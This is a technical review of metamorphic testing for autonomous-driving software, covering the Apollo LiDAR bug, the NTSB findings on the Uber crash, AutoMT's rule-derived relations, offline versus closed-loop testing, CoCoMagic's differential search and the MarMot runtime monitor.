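On 18 March 2018, between the bug report and the reply, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhou and Sun open their article with the crash and note that Uber's car used the same type of LiDAR sensor that collected their Apollo data, but add that they had no access to Uber's software. Later papers, including *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025), also mention the Apollo bug and the crash together, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that a fault like Apollo's caused the death.

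The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found otherwise. The car ran Uber's own software, which reported no sensor failure during the trip. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and LiDAR 5.2 seconds before. The software tracked her until the crash but classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms.

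The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's poor supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of self-driving car tests.

In the Apollo tests, obstacles vanished from single frames. Uber's software detected a person for more than five seconds but misjudged where she was going, and a subset relation on obstacles cannot expose that error. A more suitable relation would require the predicted path to keep following the observed movement when the same sequence of positions is replayed with a different label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

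### Later tests of Apollo and other detectors

Pham and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in a later version, Apollo 5.5. They tested it and four academic detectors on 3,769 frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving data. They moved every existing point by up to 2 centimetres, the smallest error they found in the specifications of three popular sensors. The number of obstacles Apollo detected changed by 6 to 7%, and about 16% of obstacles shifted by more than 10 centimetres. When they removed 60% of the points on each obstacle, roughly the effect of repainting a white car black, the number of detections changed by 20%.

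Removing only one point in 10,000 also affected Apollo, because it could push an obstacle's combined confidence score below the threshold. This fits the idea that the obstacles Apollo missed in 2018 were borderline. However, Pham and colleagues did not scatter points outside the region of interest, so their results do not show whether Baidu fixed the original fault.

Sensitivity also varies between detectors. The 2-centimetre shifts changed the number of detections by at most 3.1% in TED, a detector from 2023, and by as much as 17.5% in PointRCNN, from 2019. But in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) found recent detectors as vulnerable as older ones to deliberately computed attacks, which are a harsher test than random noise.

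Pham and colleagues also tried Baidu's suggested remedy on three of the academic detectors, retraining each on a mixture of one-third original and two-thirds altered frames. This made the detectors somewhat more stable under small shifts, and they performed almost as well as before on unaltered frames. Training on obstacles with 60% of their points missing helped on similar frames, but the detectors then found 4.4 to 5.1% fewer obstacles in the original data. Augmentation therefore seems a reasonable way to handle slight noise but less suitable for large changes.

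Other testers insert whole objects instead of stray points. In *MultiTest*, the expected output is the original set of obstacles plus the inserted one. This is stricter than the subset relation, because the detector must also find the new object. Valid tests are also harder to ensure, because an inserted van may hide a pedestrian whom the detector then rightly fails to report. Guo and colleagues test cars that share LiDAR data, which adds a further difficulty. Their tool calculates how each inserted object would look from every car, keeps it on the road and clear of other objects, and checks that at least one cooperating car could detect it.

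Some apparent faults in Apollo have turned out to be false alarms. In *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Han and Zhou (2020) generated unexpected situations and used metamorphic relations to separate genuine failures from false alarms. They recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7%, and the Apollo team confirmed some of the reported failures. In *Preparing Future SQA Professionals*, Zhang, Pike and colleagues (2022) describe an apparent problem in Apollo that proved to be a misunderstanding.

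A fault in LiDAR detection might do no harm if the cameras compensate for it. Tian (a different Tian from DeepTest's), Ding and colleagues examined this in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) by simulating faults such as raindrops on a camera lens or a LiDAR knocked out of position. They ran Apollo with and without each fault to exclude safety violations that also occurred without it. Combining the sensors did not always prevent violations, and when the team tested the violations it had found on a real car running Apollo 6.0, it reproduced more than 60% of them.

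Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how well lost detections predict bad driving. They altered the live LiDAR data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars. The car ran Autoware Mini, which finds obstacles by geometric clustering rather than with a neural network. They had first used recorded data to calculate the share of original detections that remained after each change, which must be 100% to satisfy the subset relation.

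Randomly thinning out the points left only 74% of detections on average, yet the car completed its route at the highest strength. *Impulse noise*, another change, left 96%, but the car failed at all three strengths. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed vehicles disappearing and reappearing between consecutive frames, and suspect that even brief gaps can cause a collision. They made only 119 test drives for all their camera and LiDAR changes together, so chance may explain some individual results. Still, the mismatch between detection rates and driving results makes it hard to say how dangerous Apollo's 2.7% was. A tracker might bridge a one-frame gap, but the gap might also come just as the car is choosing its path.

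## Relations drawn from traffic rules: AutoMT, 2025

The relations in the DeepTest and Apollo experiments only forbid unwanted changes. Traffic rules often describe how a driver should react to something, so they are a natural source of change relations. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, used language models to turn such rules into metamorphic relations and image generators to build the follow-up tests. Their tool, AutoMT, extends two earlier tools, which introduced generated weather and relations written as sentences.

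### Generated weather and hand-written rules

DeepTest simulated fog and rain by laying filters over photographs. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that these pictures look so artificial that a tester can't tell whether a wrong steering angle comes from a flaw in the network or in the picture. They instead used a *generative adversarial network*, where one network produces pictures and another classifies pictures as real or generated. They took 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube videos as training examples. The trained system condenses a sunny photograph into a list of numbers that describes its content, then draws a snowy or rainy picture from those numbers.

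DeepRoad checks an invariance relation on the steering angle. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, snow produced 11,635 violations in a network called Autumn, 4,839 in Chauffeur and 334 in Rwightman. In rain, Autumn had 5,279 violations at every tolerance from 10 to 40 degrees, so all of these errors exceeded 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. The test may also contribute, because Autumn works from the apparent motion between frames and DeepRoad redraws each frame separately, which could add flicker that real snowfall would not cause. Zhang and colleagues concede that they had no good standard for judging the generated images and that the generator sometimes drops a tree or a car.

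Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, let testers write a relation as an English if-then sentence. For example, a tester can require the car to slow down by at least 30% if a pedestrian appears at the roadside. The program analyses the grammar of the sentence, pastes a pedestrian into each photograph and checks

(v − v′) / v ≥ 0.30

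where v is the speed that the network predicts for the original photograph and v′ the speed for the altered one.

The researchers tried seven such rules on three networks. When any reduction in speed was enough to pass, a network based on the image classifier ResNet101 violated the pedestrian rule in 12.8% of cases. When they required a reduction of at least 10%, it violated the rule in 88.9%, so most of its earlier passes were reductions of less than 10%. A network whose speed varied at random would also pass the looser version about half the time.

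### From a traffic rule to a test

Liang and colleagues went through the official rulebooks by hand and selected 38 rules from Germany and 72 from California. AutoMT does the rest:

1. **Draft the relation.** Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B) each rewrite the rule in a "Given-When-Then" form that programmers use for specifications. "Given" names the type of road, "When" the change to the scene and "Then" the expected reaction. The models have to choose from a fixed vocabulary, which a language model proposed and two driving experts corrected.
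2. **Choose a draft.** GPT-4o answers three yes-or-no questions about each draft: whether the rule mentions all its parts, whether the draft and the rule support each other, and whether the parts fit together. AutoMT keeps the draft with the fewest noes.
3. **Describe a recorded scene.** GPT-4o looks at a short clip from a real drive and lists the time of day, weather, road type and nearby objects. AutoMT adds the car's recorded speed and steering angle.
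4. **Match the two.** AutoMT searches its database for relations that suit the scene and, among those that do, prefers the one it has used least.
5. **Edit a picture.** To add an object, the image generator FLUX.1-Fill repaints a selected area. To replace the weather or the time of day, InstructPix2Pix alters the whole picture according to a written instruction such as "make it rainy".
6. **Turn the picture into a clip.** VISTA, a video generator trained on driving footage, continues the scene from the edited picture at the car's recorded speed. Editing every frame separately would make the added object flicker.
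7. **Compare the outputs.** The driving network predicts a speed and a steering angle for each frame of both clips, and AutoMT compares the medians.

The second step assumes that language models seldom invent the same thing independently, so it offers less protection against a mistake that all three drafts share. Language models also give different answers from run to run. For this reason, *AgenticMeta*, a later tool for simulated physical systems, separates the drafting of relations from their refinement. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026), which presents the tool, still reports that fully repeatable results are difficult to achieve.

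### A red light, worked through

One of the rules tells drivers to stop at a steady red light before they enter the crosswalk or intersection. AutoMT's version is:

- Given that the car approaches an intersection,
- when AutoMT adds a red light at the roadside,
- then the car should slow down.

Suppose a clip shows a car approaching an intersection without a traffic light. AutoMT adds a red light to the picture and generates a new one-second clip of ten frames. The relation holds if the network's median predicted speed on the new clip falls below a lower limit, which Liang and colleagues derive from how much the predictions of all the tested networks vary. If the network predicts 8 metres per second on the original clip and the limit is 7.4 (both numbers are invented), then a prediction of 7.8 on the new clip violates the relation and 6.5 satisfies it.

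The rule in the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* is "A red traffic signal light means STOP", but AutoMT checks for only four reactions: slow down, turn left, turn right, and keep current speed and direction. "Slow down" is the closest of these to stopping, and the check on the draft relations accepted it. But a car that enters the intersection at 6.5 metres per second (23 km/h) has run the red light, even if it slowed down first.

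The limit also grows as the networks disagree more, so each network has to slow down more to pass when it should slow down, and can vary its speed more when it should keep it steady. Adding another network to the experiment could therefore change the results for the networks already in it.

### Fewer than half of the follow-ups were valid

Three experts in metamorphic testing compared each relation with its rule. They agreed or strongly agreed that the two matched in 93.3% of their ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California. Liang and colleagues used *Fleiss' kappa* (κ) to measure how consistent the experts were with one another. It is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. For California κ was 0.94, but for Germany it was only 0.42, where unfamiliar signs and translation may have caused confusion.

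Producing the images was much harder than writing the relations. Liang and colleagues compared AutoMT with three alternatives on 217 German and 167 Californian clips. In two alternatives, GPT-4o wrote a relation for each clip without the fixed vocabulary, and it was given the traffic rules in only one of the two. The third picked at random from nine relations that people had written for earlier studies. All four methods used the same image tools. The table gives the share of follow-ups that passed three automatic checks.

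| Source of the relation | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMT | 40.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o without traffic rules | 36.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o with traffic rules | 31.5% | 19.6% |
| Hand-written | 50.4% | 38.8% |

AutoMT and the hand-written relations are almost level on average, at 44.3% and 44.6%. AutoMT has the advantage in variety, with 46 different changes in its valid follow-ups compared with nine for the hand-written relations. The fixed vocabulary seems to matter more than access to the rules. Without that vocabulary, GPT-4o wrote instructions that were too detailed for the image tools to carry out.

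Most of the failures came from the image editing. The requested change was visible in only 46% of the German follow-up test cases and 50% of the Californian ones, while the road type stayed the same in about 98%. Newer image generators would probably do better, and Liang and colleagues designed AutoMT so that testers can swap them in.

These percentages depend on other AI models, because GPT-4o judged whether the road type had changed and similar models made the other two checks. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, tested an automatic check of this kind, which compares the outline of the road before and after editing, against human judgement. People reached a clear verdict on 87 pairs of pictures. The check had passed 51 of these, only 3 of which people considered invalid, but it had rejected 16 of the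 64 that people considered valid.

Even a small share of invalid pictures can distort the results, because they tend to be concentrated among the failures. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which tests image classifiers with generated pictures, human raters accepted 99.7% of a random sample of the pictures as valid, but only 82.7% of those that the classifier got wrong. A tester who checks a random sample will therefore overestimate how many of the failures are valid.

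AutoMT changes the weather in images with InstructPix2Pix, one of three editing methods that Baresi and colleagues used in a driving simulator. People found its images the least realistic of the three, and it caused the most failures. In the scenes least like one network's training data, that network left the road 66 times with InstructPix2Pix and 7 times with a method that repaints only the surroundings of the road. Baresi and colleagues suspect that the unrealistic images partly misled the network, although these images also differed more from its training data.

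In AutoMT, the source test is a real recording and the follow-up is a generated clip, so a network may react to the clip's artificial look rather than to the red light. Generating a clip from the unedited picture would help separate the two effects, but Liang and colleagues do not report such a control.

### Violation rates in six networks

Liang and colleagues trained six networks to predict speed and steering angle. Four take a single frame as input: PilotNet, designed by NVIDIA; Epoch, one of the networks tested in DeepTest; and two based on the image classifiers ResNet101 and VGG16. The other two, CNN-LSTM and CNN3D, take several frames.

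| Network | AutoMT, Germany | Hand-written, Germany | AutoMT, California | Hand-written, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet | 19.1% | 13.1% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Epoch | 9.1% | 4.9% | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| ResNet101 | 25.7% | 11.4% | 21.7% | 15.7% |
| VGG16 | 27.8% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 15.9% |
| CNN-LSTM | 16.7% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| CNN3D | 18.2% | 16.3% | 11.6% | 8.9% |

AutoMT has the higher rate in all twelve comparisons and also beats both versions of GPT-4o throughout. Liang and colleagues attribute this to its wider range of changes, such as a collision ahead or a dust storm. Some of the hand-written changes had little effect because the scene already contained something similar, for example when the tool added a car to a street that already had cars on it.

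The paper defines the violation rate as a share of follow-up tests but leaves unclear whether invalid tests count. They probably do, since 44% of a random sample of valid pairs were violations, far more than any rate in the table. If so, a method could raise its rate just by producing more valid follow-ups. That would not explain AutoMT's lead in Germany, where the hand-written relations produced more valid follow-ups.

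Dust storms and collisions may expose more real faults, or they may just be situations where the relation or the picture is more often wrong.

### What a violation is worth

Deng and colleagues had already asked 64 drivers whether one network's predictions were reasonable. For most of the rules, the drivers rated the violations as reasonable, with a median score of 6 out of 7. The researchers still concluded that the violations were probably real errors. The sample contained few violations (about 5% of the pairs for the pedestrian rules), so it is weak evidence either way.

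Liang and colleagues obtained a more balanced sample. They showed 118 valid pairs of clips to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the network's predicted speed or steering angle in the follow-up clip was reasonable given the change.

| | Drivers saw a fault | Drivers saw no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% (true alarm) | 14.8% (false alarm) |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% (missed fault) | 36.9% (correct pass) |

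The relations reported violations in 44.1% of cases, and drivers saw faults in 48.3%. Both found a fault in 29.3% of cases, so drivers agreed with about 66% of the reported violations (29.3 ÷ 44.1), and the relations caught about 61% of the faults that drivers saw (29.3 ÷ 48.3).

Drivers saw a fault in 48% of cases, so an alarm raised at random would be right 48% of the time. A violated relation raises the probability of a perceived fault to 66%, and a satisfied one lowers it to 34%. These shifts are large enough to help decide which clips to look at first, but too small to settle whether a particular clip contains a fault.

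The drivers' judgments were not a reliable standard either, since they often disagreed with each other about the same clip (κ = 0.25). Applying the simplest form of kappa to the table above gives about 0.32 for agreement between the relations and the drivers. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the drivers used a five-point scale, but they suggest that the relations agreed with the drivers about as well as the drivers agreed with each other. Some of the false alarms and missed faults must reflect disagreement among the drivers rather than errors in the relations.

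The quality of the clips may have influenced the drivers too. They rated the follow-ups' realism at 3.6 out of 5 on average. One driver noticed that trees had vanished when AutoMT added a group of pedestrians; the image generator had removed the trees to make room. Another complained that a clip with an added yellow light was blurry and unnaturally smooth.

### Speed limits, red lights and snow

Some of the disagreements come from the way AutoMT translates the rules. A German rule forbids driving faster than the limit on a sign. AutoMT turned this into a relation requiring the car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, and one expert strongly disagreed. A car already travelling at 40 km/h has no reason to slow down. The relation for a Californian rule about green lights required the car to keep its current speed, but a car waiting at the light should start moving.

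Liang and colleagues reply that the matching step handles this by choosing only scenes where the car is above the limit or already moving. If the language model matches scenes correctly, this step can remove the false alarms, but the relation will still miss some faults. For example, a car that slows from 100 to 90 km/h when it passes the sign satisfies the relation and still breaks the law. The original rule doesn't need a comparison, since a tester can check whether v′ ≤ 50 km/h on the follow-up.

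The red-light rule is also an absolute requirement, and the relation drawn from it missed a fault in the study with drivers. A network slowed down for an added red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. Liang and colleagues explain that such networks rarely predict a speed of zero because of biases in their training data. That may well be the cause, but the drivers were still right to call the failure to stop a fault. Metamorphic relations are better suited to comparative rules, such as the advice to drive more slowly at night, which Deng and colleagues took from a German handbook.

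The correct reaction to snow is harder to judge. In one pair, AutoMT added snow and the network kept its speed. This violated the relation, but drivers thought the conditions were safe enough. Liang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different driving habits and maintain that a car should in principle slow down in snow.

German law partly supports both sides. The road traffic regulations (Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt, *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, 2022) require drivers to adapt their speed to the weather, but set a specific limit, 50 km/h, only when fog, snow or rain reduces visibility to less than 50 metres. A car travelling at 90 km/h in heavy snow must therefore slow down, while one already moving slowly in light snow may not need to. A better relation would account for the original speed, the visibility and the condition of the road surface.

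Researchers disagree about whether snow should change the steering angle. DeepRoad's tests require the same angle as in sunshine. Baresi and colleagues left snowy conversions out of their tests because a slippery road might require a different angle. Their simulator changed only the camera images, so the car would have kept its normal grip on a road that looked icy.

### Small networks and rare faults

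All six networks are small research models that turn low-resolution pictures directly into a speed and a steering angle. They have no map, laser sensor or separate route-planning stage. Four of them predict the speed from a single still picture, in which the car's motion is barely visible, so they probably learn which speeds are typical of which roads. Liang and colleagues plan to move from recorded clips to a simulator, where a car that brakes too late would actually reach the intersection.

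The alarms would be less reliable for a better system, because the networks tested were weak and drivers saw a fault in almost half of the pairs. If a stronger network made mistakes in only 5% of pairs, 1,000 pairs would contain 50 faults. At the rates found in the study, the relations would catch 61% of the faults, or about 30, and raise a false alarm in 29% of the other pairs, or about 272. Only one alarm in ten would then be right.

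A similar calculation applies to *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025), which judged alarms by crashes recorded in a simulator instead of by drivers' opinions. Its three relations, which use generated pictures, caught 69 to 72% of the crashes, and 61 to 66% of their alarms were right. The paper reports that DeepRoad caught 22% of the crashes and that 15% of its alarms were right. However, the new relations were tested on 480 cases without a crash, and DeepRoad on 3,901. With the same false-alarm rates on 3,901 cases, only 16 to 19% of the new relations' alarms would have been right. They would still catch about three times as many crashes as DeepRoad, but they would also raise more than twice as many false alarms.

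## Whole-car tests in simulation and checks made while driving

Single-frame tests can't show whether a car would recover from a steering error, or whether small errors would add up until it left its lane. Several researchers have therefore run single-frame and closed-loop tests on the same networks to find out how well single-frame results predict driving performance.

### Single frames against whole drives

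In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three steering networks from the Udacity competition. The study extended their *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the first experiment of this kind, which covered only Autumn and Chauffeur.

Ul Haq and colleagues generated 90 scenes in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. In the single-frame test, the simulator steered the car, and the network only returned a steering angle for each picture. The network passed if its angle differed from the simulator's by less than 2.5 degrees on average. In the closed-loop test, the network drove, and it passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane's centre. The researchers matched the two limits by calculating that, at 30 km/h, an error of 2.5 degrees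 moves the car about one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds, a conservative reaction time for a driver.

| Network | Passed both tests | Failed only the closed-loop test | Failed only the single-frame test | Failed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests gave different results in 46% of scenes for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda, nearly always because the single-frame test passed a scene that the whole-car test failed. In one scene, the error stayed below 1 degree in every frame, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. In the two exceptions, the results were near the limits, and the road ended before the car could drift further.

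These networks failed 224 of the 270 closed-loop runs in the simulator, so the rate of disagreement might be quite different for better networks. A more informative result is that the single-frame test missed 150 of those 224 failures, or 67%. A large average error, however, reliably predicted failure, since 74 of the 76 scenes with one also ended in a closed-loop failure.

A network that steers 15 degrees wrong in one frame and perfectly in the next fifty has an average error of about 0.3 degrees, so it would have passed. DeepTest counts such isolated errors as violations, but the study doesn't show how many of them a car would recover from.

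Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which offline testing is enough. They simulated more than 700 scenes over about 350 hours, but their best rule for predicting when offline and online results agree was right only 71% of the time. Some rules for predicting disagreement were more accurate. For example, Autumn's offline and online results differed in about 95% of scenes on curved roads.

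Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the comparison in 2023, adding a radio-controlled model car, and reached a more favourable view of single-frame tests. They found that failures in these tests match those of the whole car if the tester looks at the stretch just before the car fails, uses images similar to those the car receives there, and has accurate labels. However, a tester usually learns where a car fails by letting it drive.

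For this reason, a newer tool, *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), starts from the whole-car run. It records the messages that pass between the parts of a driving system during a simulated drive, then uses them to rebuild the inputs of the planning module, which chooses the car's path. Tests of this module alone detected the same 658 collisions as the full simulation, gave the same result every time, and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44 to 78%. Testing one component therefore seems well suited to studying a known failure, even if it is a poor way to find new ones.

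### Comparing two versions of a driving system

Closed-loop tests are slow, so testers need to choose them carefully. Each test took about two minutes in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's tool, CoCoMagic, searches for situations in which an update has changed how a driving system behaves. Developers retrain these systems often, and a new version may handle some situations worse than the old one.

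Running two versions on the same input and comparing them is called *differential testing*. It shows that the versions differ, but not which one behaves better, so CoCoMagic combines it with metamorphic relations. The source test is a drive through a simulated scene, and the follow-up test is the same drive after one or more changes to the scene. Let E be the extent to which a version violates the relation between the two drives, with zero or less meaning that the relation holds. The search looks for the largest value of

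difference = |max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|

In one case it found, a car crosses an empty intersection in clear weather. The follow-up test adds rain and a pedestrian on the crosswalk, so the car should slow down. The old version stopped at a safe distance, so max(E_old, 0) = 0. The new version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian, with E_new = 1.14, a difference of 1.14.

If the old version had driven past the pedestrian in the same way, the difference would have been 0 and the search would have moved on. CoCoMagic therefore misses faults that both versions share, even serious ones. Its predecessor, CoCoMEGA, can find such faults because it searches for violations in a single version.

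Subtracting one violation from the other also reduces the harm from a badly chosen relation if both versions violate it equally. Some of the 11 relations in the experiments are doubtful. Five require the car to slow down, for example at night, in rain or behind an added vehicle. The other six require it to steer in the same way around an obstacle after a change such as a different starting position for the car. Yousefizadeh and colleagues mention moving the car to another lane as one way to change the starting position, but a car in another lane may not need to steer around the obstacle. The results below are for the five speed relations unless stated otherwise.

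### How scenes and changes evolve together

A scene has many settings, including the weather and the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian, and each change adds more. An *evolutionary algorithm* searches such a space by keeping a population of candidates, combining the best ones and altering the results at random. CoCoMagic keeps two populations, one of five scenes and one of five lists of changes, and repeats these steps:

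1. Pair each scene with the lists of changes in a small archive of earlier ones, and each list of changes with the scenes in a similar archive.
2. Simulate every new pair with both versions of the driving system and calculate the difference.
3. Score each scene by its best pair, and do the same for each list of changes.
4. Lower the scores of candidates that are too unlike recorded drives.
5. Refill each archive with the candidate that scored highest and two others chosen for variety.
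6. Breed new candidates from high-scoring parents. A new scene might take the weather from one parent and the pedestrians from the other, with a few random alterations.

Scoring by the best pair matters because an average over all pairs would hide a scene that reveals a difference with only one of the changes. For example, an empty intersection might show no difference between the two versions in rain or at night, but show one when a pedestrian is added.

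All the changes in one search must have the same expected effect. A search can combine rain with a pedestrian because each should make the car slow down. A change that should not affect the steering needs a separate search.

### What counts as realistic

Without some limit, the search might drift towards scenes that no car would ever meet. Yousefizadeh and colleagues therefore collected about 800 scenes from drives through four towns in eight kinds of weather. CoCoMagic measures how far a candidate pair is from the nearest of these scenes. If this distance exceeds a threshold θ, it divides the score by

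e^(6.66 × (distance − θ))

An excess of 0.1 roughly halves the score, and an excess of 0.5 divides it by 28.

The rule uses only whichever of the two scenes is closer to a recorded one, so an ordinary source scene can have a very odd follow-up. All the recorded drives also took place in CARLA, the same simulator as the tests, so a "realistic" scene is one that resembles earlier simulated traffic.

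The search can also start from recorded scenes instead of random ones. The table compares the variants, with ten runs of each.

| Variant | Average distance from recorded scenes | Average difference between versions | Distinct cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, random start | 2.94 | 1.41 | baseline |
| Penalty only | 2.73 | 1.35 | 4% fewer |
| Recorded start only | 1.89 | 1.20 | 21% fewer |
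| Penalty and recorded start | 1.55 | 0.91 | 34% fewer |

The starting scenes matter much more than the penalty. More familiar scenes also tend to reveal fewer and milder differences, although only both measures together reduced the average difference by a statistically significant amount.

### What the search found

Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested InterFuser, which combines cameras with LiDAR and ranked among the best on CARLA's public leaderboard. The new version was the original retrained on additional simulated data. They compared CoCoMagic with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which treats a scene and its changes as a single candidate. Each method ran ten times with a budget of 500 simulations.

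The cases that CoCoMagic found had an average difference of 1.55, compared with 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for the genetic algorithm. It also found more distinct cases, and found them sooner. On a measure that rewards both, it scored 126% higher than the genetic algorithm and 169% higher than random search. The genetic algorithm did better only when mild differences counted but the cases had to be very unlike one another.

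The genetic algorithm found milder cases than random search did, so guidance alone doesn't guarantee better tests. *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* (2024) repeated an experiment in which a search guided by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) had beaten random search, but in the repeat the guided search did no better than random. CoCoMagic's lead is large, but it comes from one driving system, one retraining and one simulator, so an independent repeat would be very useful.

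Simulated drives vary from run to run, so Yousefizadeh and colleagues repeated a test twice whenever its violation exceeded 0.2 and used the median of the three results. Across all 11 relations, CoCoMagic initially reported 412 violations above 0.2, and 53 of them (13%) disappeared after the extra runs. The remaining 359 are unlikely to be flukes, but some may come from a relation that doesn't apply to the scene.

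### Explaining the differences

To show developers what the simulated scenes have in common, CoCoMagic uses *RuleFit*, which builds decision trees, turns their branches into if-then rules and keeps a small set that predicts the difference between the versions. According to one rule, the new InterFuser did worse when it was moving slowly and a pedestrian on the left was extremely close. According to another, it did better when moving slowly in very dark conditions.

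There are at most 30 rules, with about two conditions each. Their predictions were off by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.67 and 0.68 for two standard methods that use a thousand or more branches, so keeping the list readable loses little accuracy. But 0.71 is a large error when the differences average between about 0.9 and 1.6, so the rules are only a rough guide.

Four engineers from the industry rated ten of the rules, translated into plain English, at 4.0 out of 5 for clarity and 3.8 for usefulness in deciding what to test next. That is a reasonable use for the rules, which describe only the situations in which the versions differ. They don't identify which training data or which part of the network is responsible, although the method is called root cause analysis by Yousefizadeh and colleagues, who present the rules as starting points.

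### MarMot: the same checks on board

Tests before release can't cover every road, so *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) introduces a monitor, MarMot, that checks the steering network while the car drives. MarMot alters each camera frame, runs the network again on the altered frame and compares the two outputs. Only the output for the original frame steers the car. The check needs no labels, so it also works on roads that nobody has recorded.

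MarMot uses five relations:

| Relation | Change to the frame | Expected steering |
|---|---|---|
| Darkening | subtract 77 from every pixel value (range 0 to 255) | unchanged |
| Contrast | set the colour saturation of every pixel to 50 out of 255 | unchanged |
| Noise | alter each pixel by up to 20% at random | unchanged |
| Blur | average each pixel with its neighbours in a strip of five | unchanged |
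| Mirroring | swap left and right | same angle in the opposite direction |

Ayerdi and colleagues call the second change "increase contrast", though the setting they give evens out the colours instead. The first four are invariance relations and mirroring is a change relation. All five changes need little computation, whereas image generators like AutoMT's would be far too slow in a moving car.

If the network returns s for the original frame and m for its mirror image, the disagreement is |−s − m|. For example, if it steers 6 degrees left on the original (s = −6) and 2 degrees right on the mirror image (m = 2), the disagreement is |6 − 2| = 4 degrees. A network that always steers 5 degrees left has a disagreement of 10 degrees on every frame, although it satisfies the four invariance relations. A network that always steers straight ahead satisfies all five relations. Mirroring also requires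 a camera in the middle of the car and a task that is the same on both sides, which rules out overtaking.

To avoid reacting to a single odd frame, MarMot adds up the disagreements of the last ten frames, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on from the newest frame to the oldest. It raises an alarm when the sum for a relation exceeds that relation's threshold, which Ayerdi and colleagues set 10% above the highest value seen in seven normal laps. If the network had a memory of earlier frames, MarMot would also have to keep the altered frames out of that memory.

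### Alarms on a small robot car

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on recordings from a LeoRover, a four-wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape at up to 0.4 metres per second. In every failing run, the robot left the track for one of three reasons. In 104 runs, a filter such as fog or noise corrupted the camera images. In 18 runs, the researchers interfered with the real surroundings, for example by covering the tape, shining a torch or placing an obstacle. In 60 runs, the steering network was a mutant they had deliberately trained badly, using wrong labels, noisy pictures or an unsuitable learning rate.

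MarMot was compared with three other monitors. *SelfOracle* trains a second network to compress and rebuild the steering network's training images, and treats any image it rebuilds poorly as unfamiliar. An *ensemble* runs ten separately trained steering networks and measures how much they disagree. *MC Dropout* runs one network 16 times, with different neurons switched off at random each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

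The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm. The figure before the slash is for the first test track, and the figure after it is for the second. Alarms on normal laps are false alarms.

| Monitor | Image filters | Changed surroundings | Badly trained networks | Normal laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirroring | 35% / 65% | 44% / 56% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 10% |
| MarMot, darkening | 15% / 33% | 33% / 33% | 83% / 83% | 0% / 0% |
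| MarMot, contrast | 6% / 4% | 22% / 33% | 77% / 77% | 0% / 0% |
| MarMot, noise | 6% / 8% | 22% / 0% | 83% / 83% | 0% / 0% |
| MarMot, blur | 4% / 12% | 0% / 22% | 83% / 83% | 0% / 0% |
| SelfOracle, best version | 17% / 27% | 18% / 11% | 12% / 9% | 0% / 0% |
| Ensemble | 31% / 37% | 11% / 11% | 53% / 33% | 7% / 3% |
| MC Dropout | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 33% | 0% / 0% |

Mirroring ranks first for every type of failure. All of MarMot's relations also detect badly trained networks far more often than the other monitors do. SelfOracle is bound to struggle with these networks because it looks only at the images, which are normal until the robot starts to go wrong. Badly trained networks also leave more time for detection, since the robot stayed on the track for an average of 20 to 40 seconds with one, but for only 5 to 7 seconds after an outside disturbance began. The figures for changed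 surroundings are uncertain because each comes from just nine runs.

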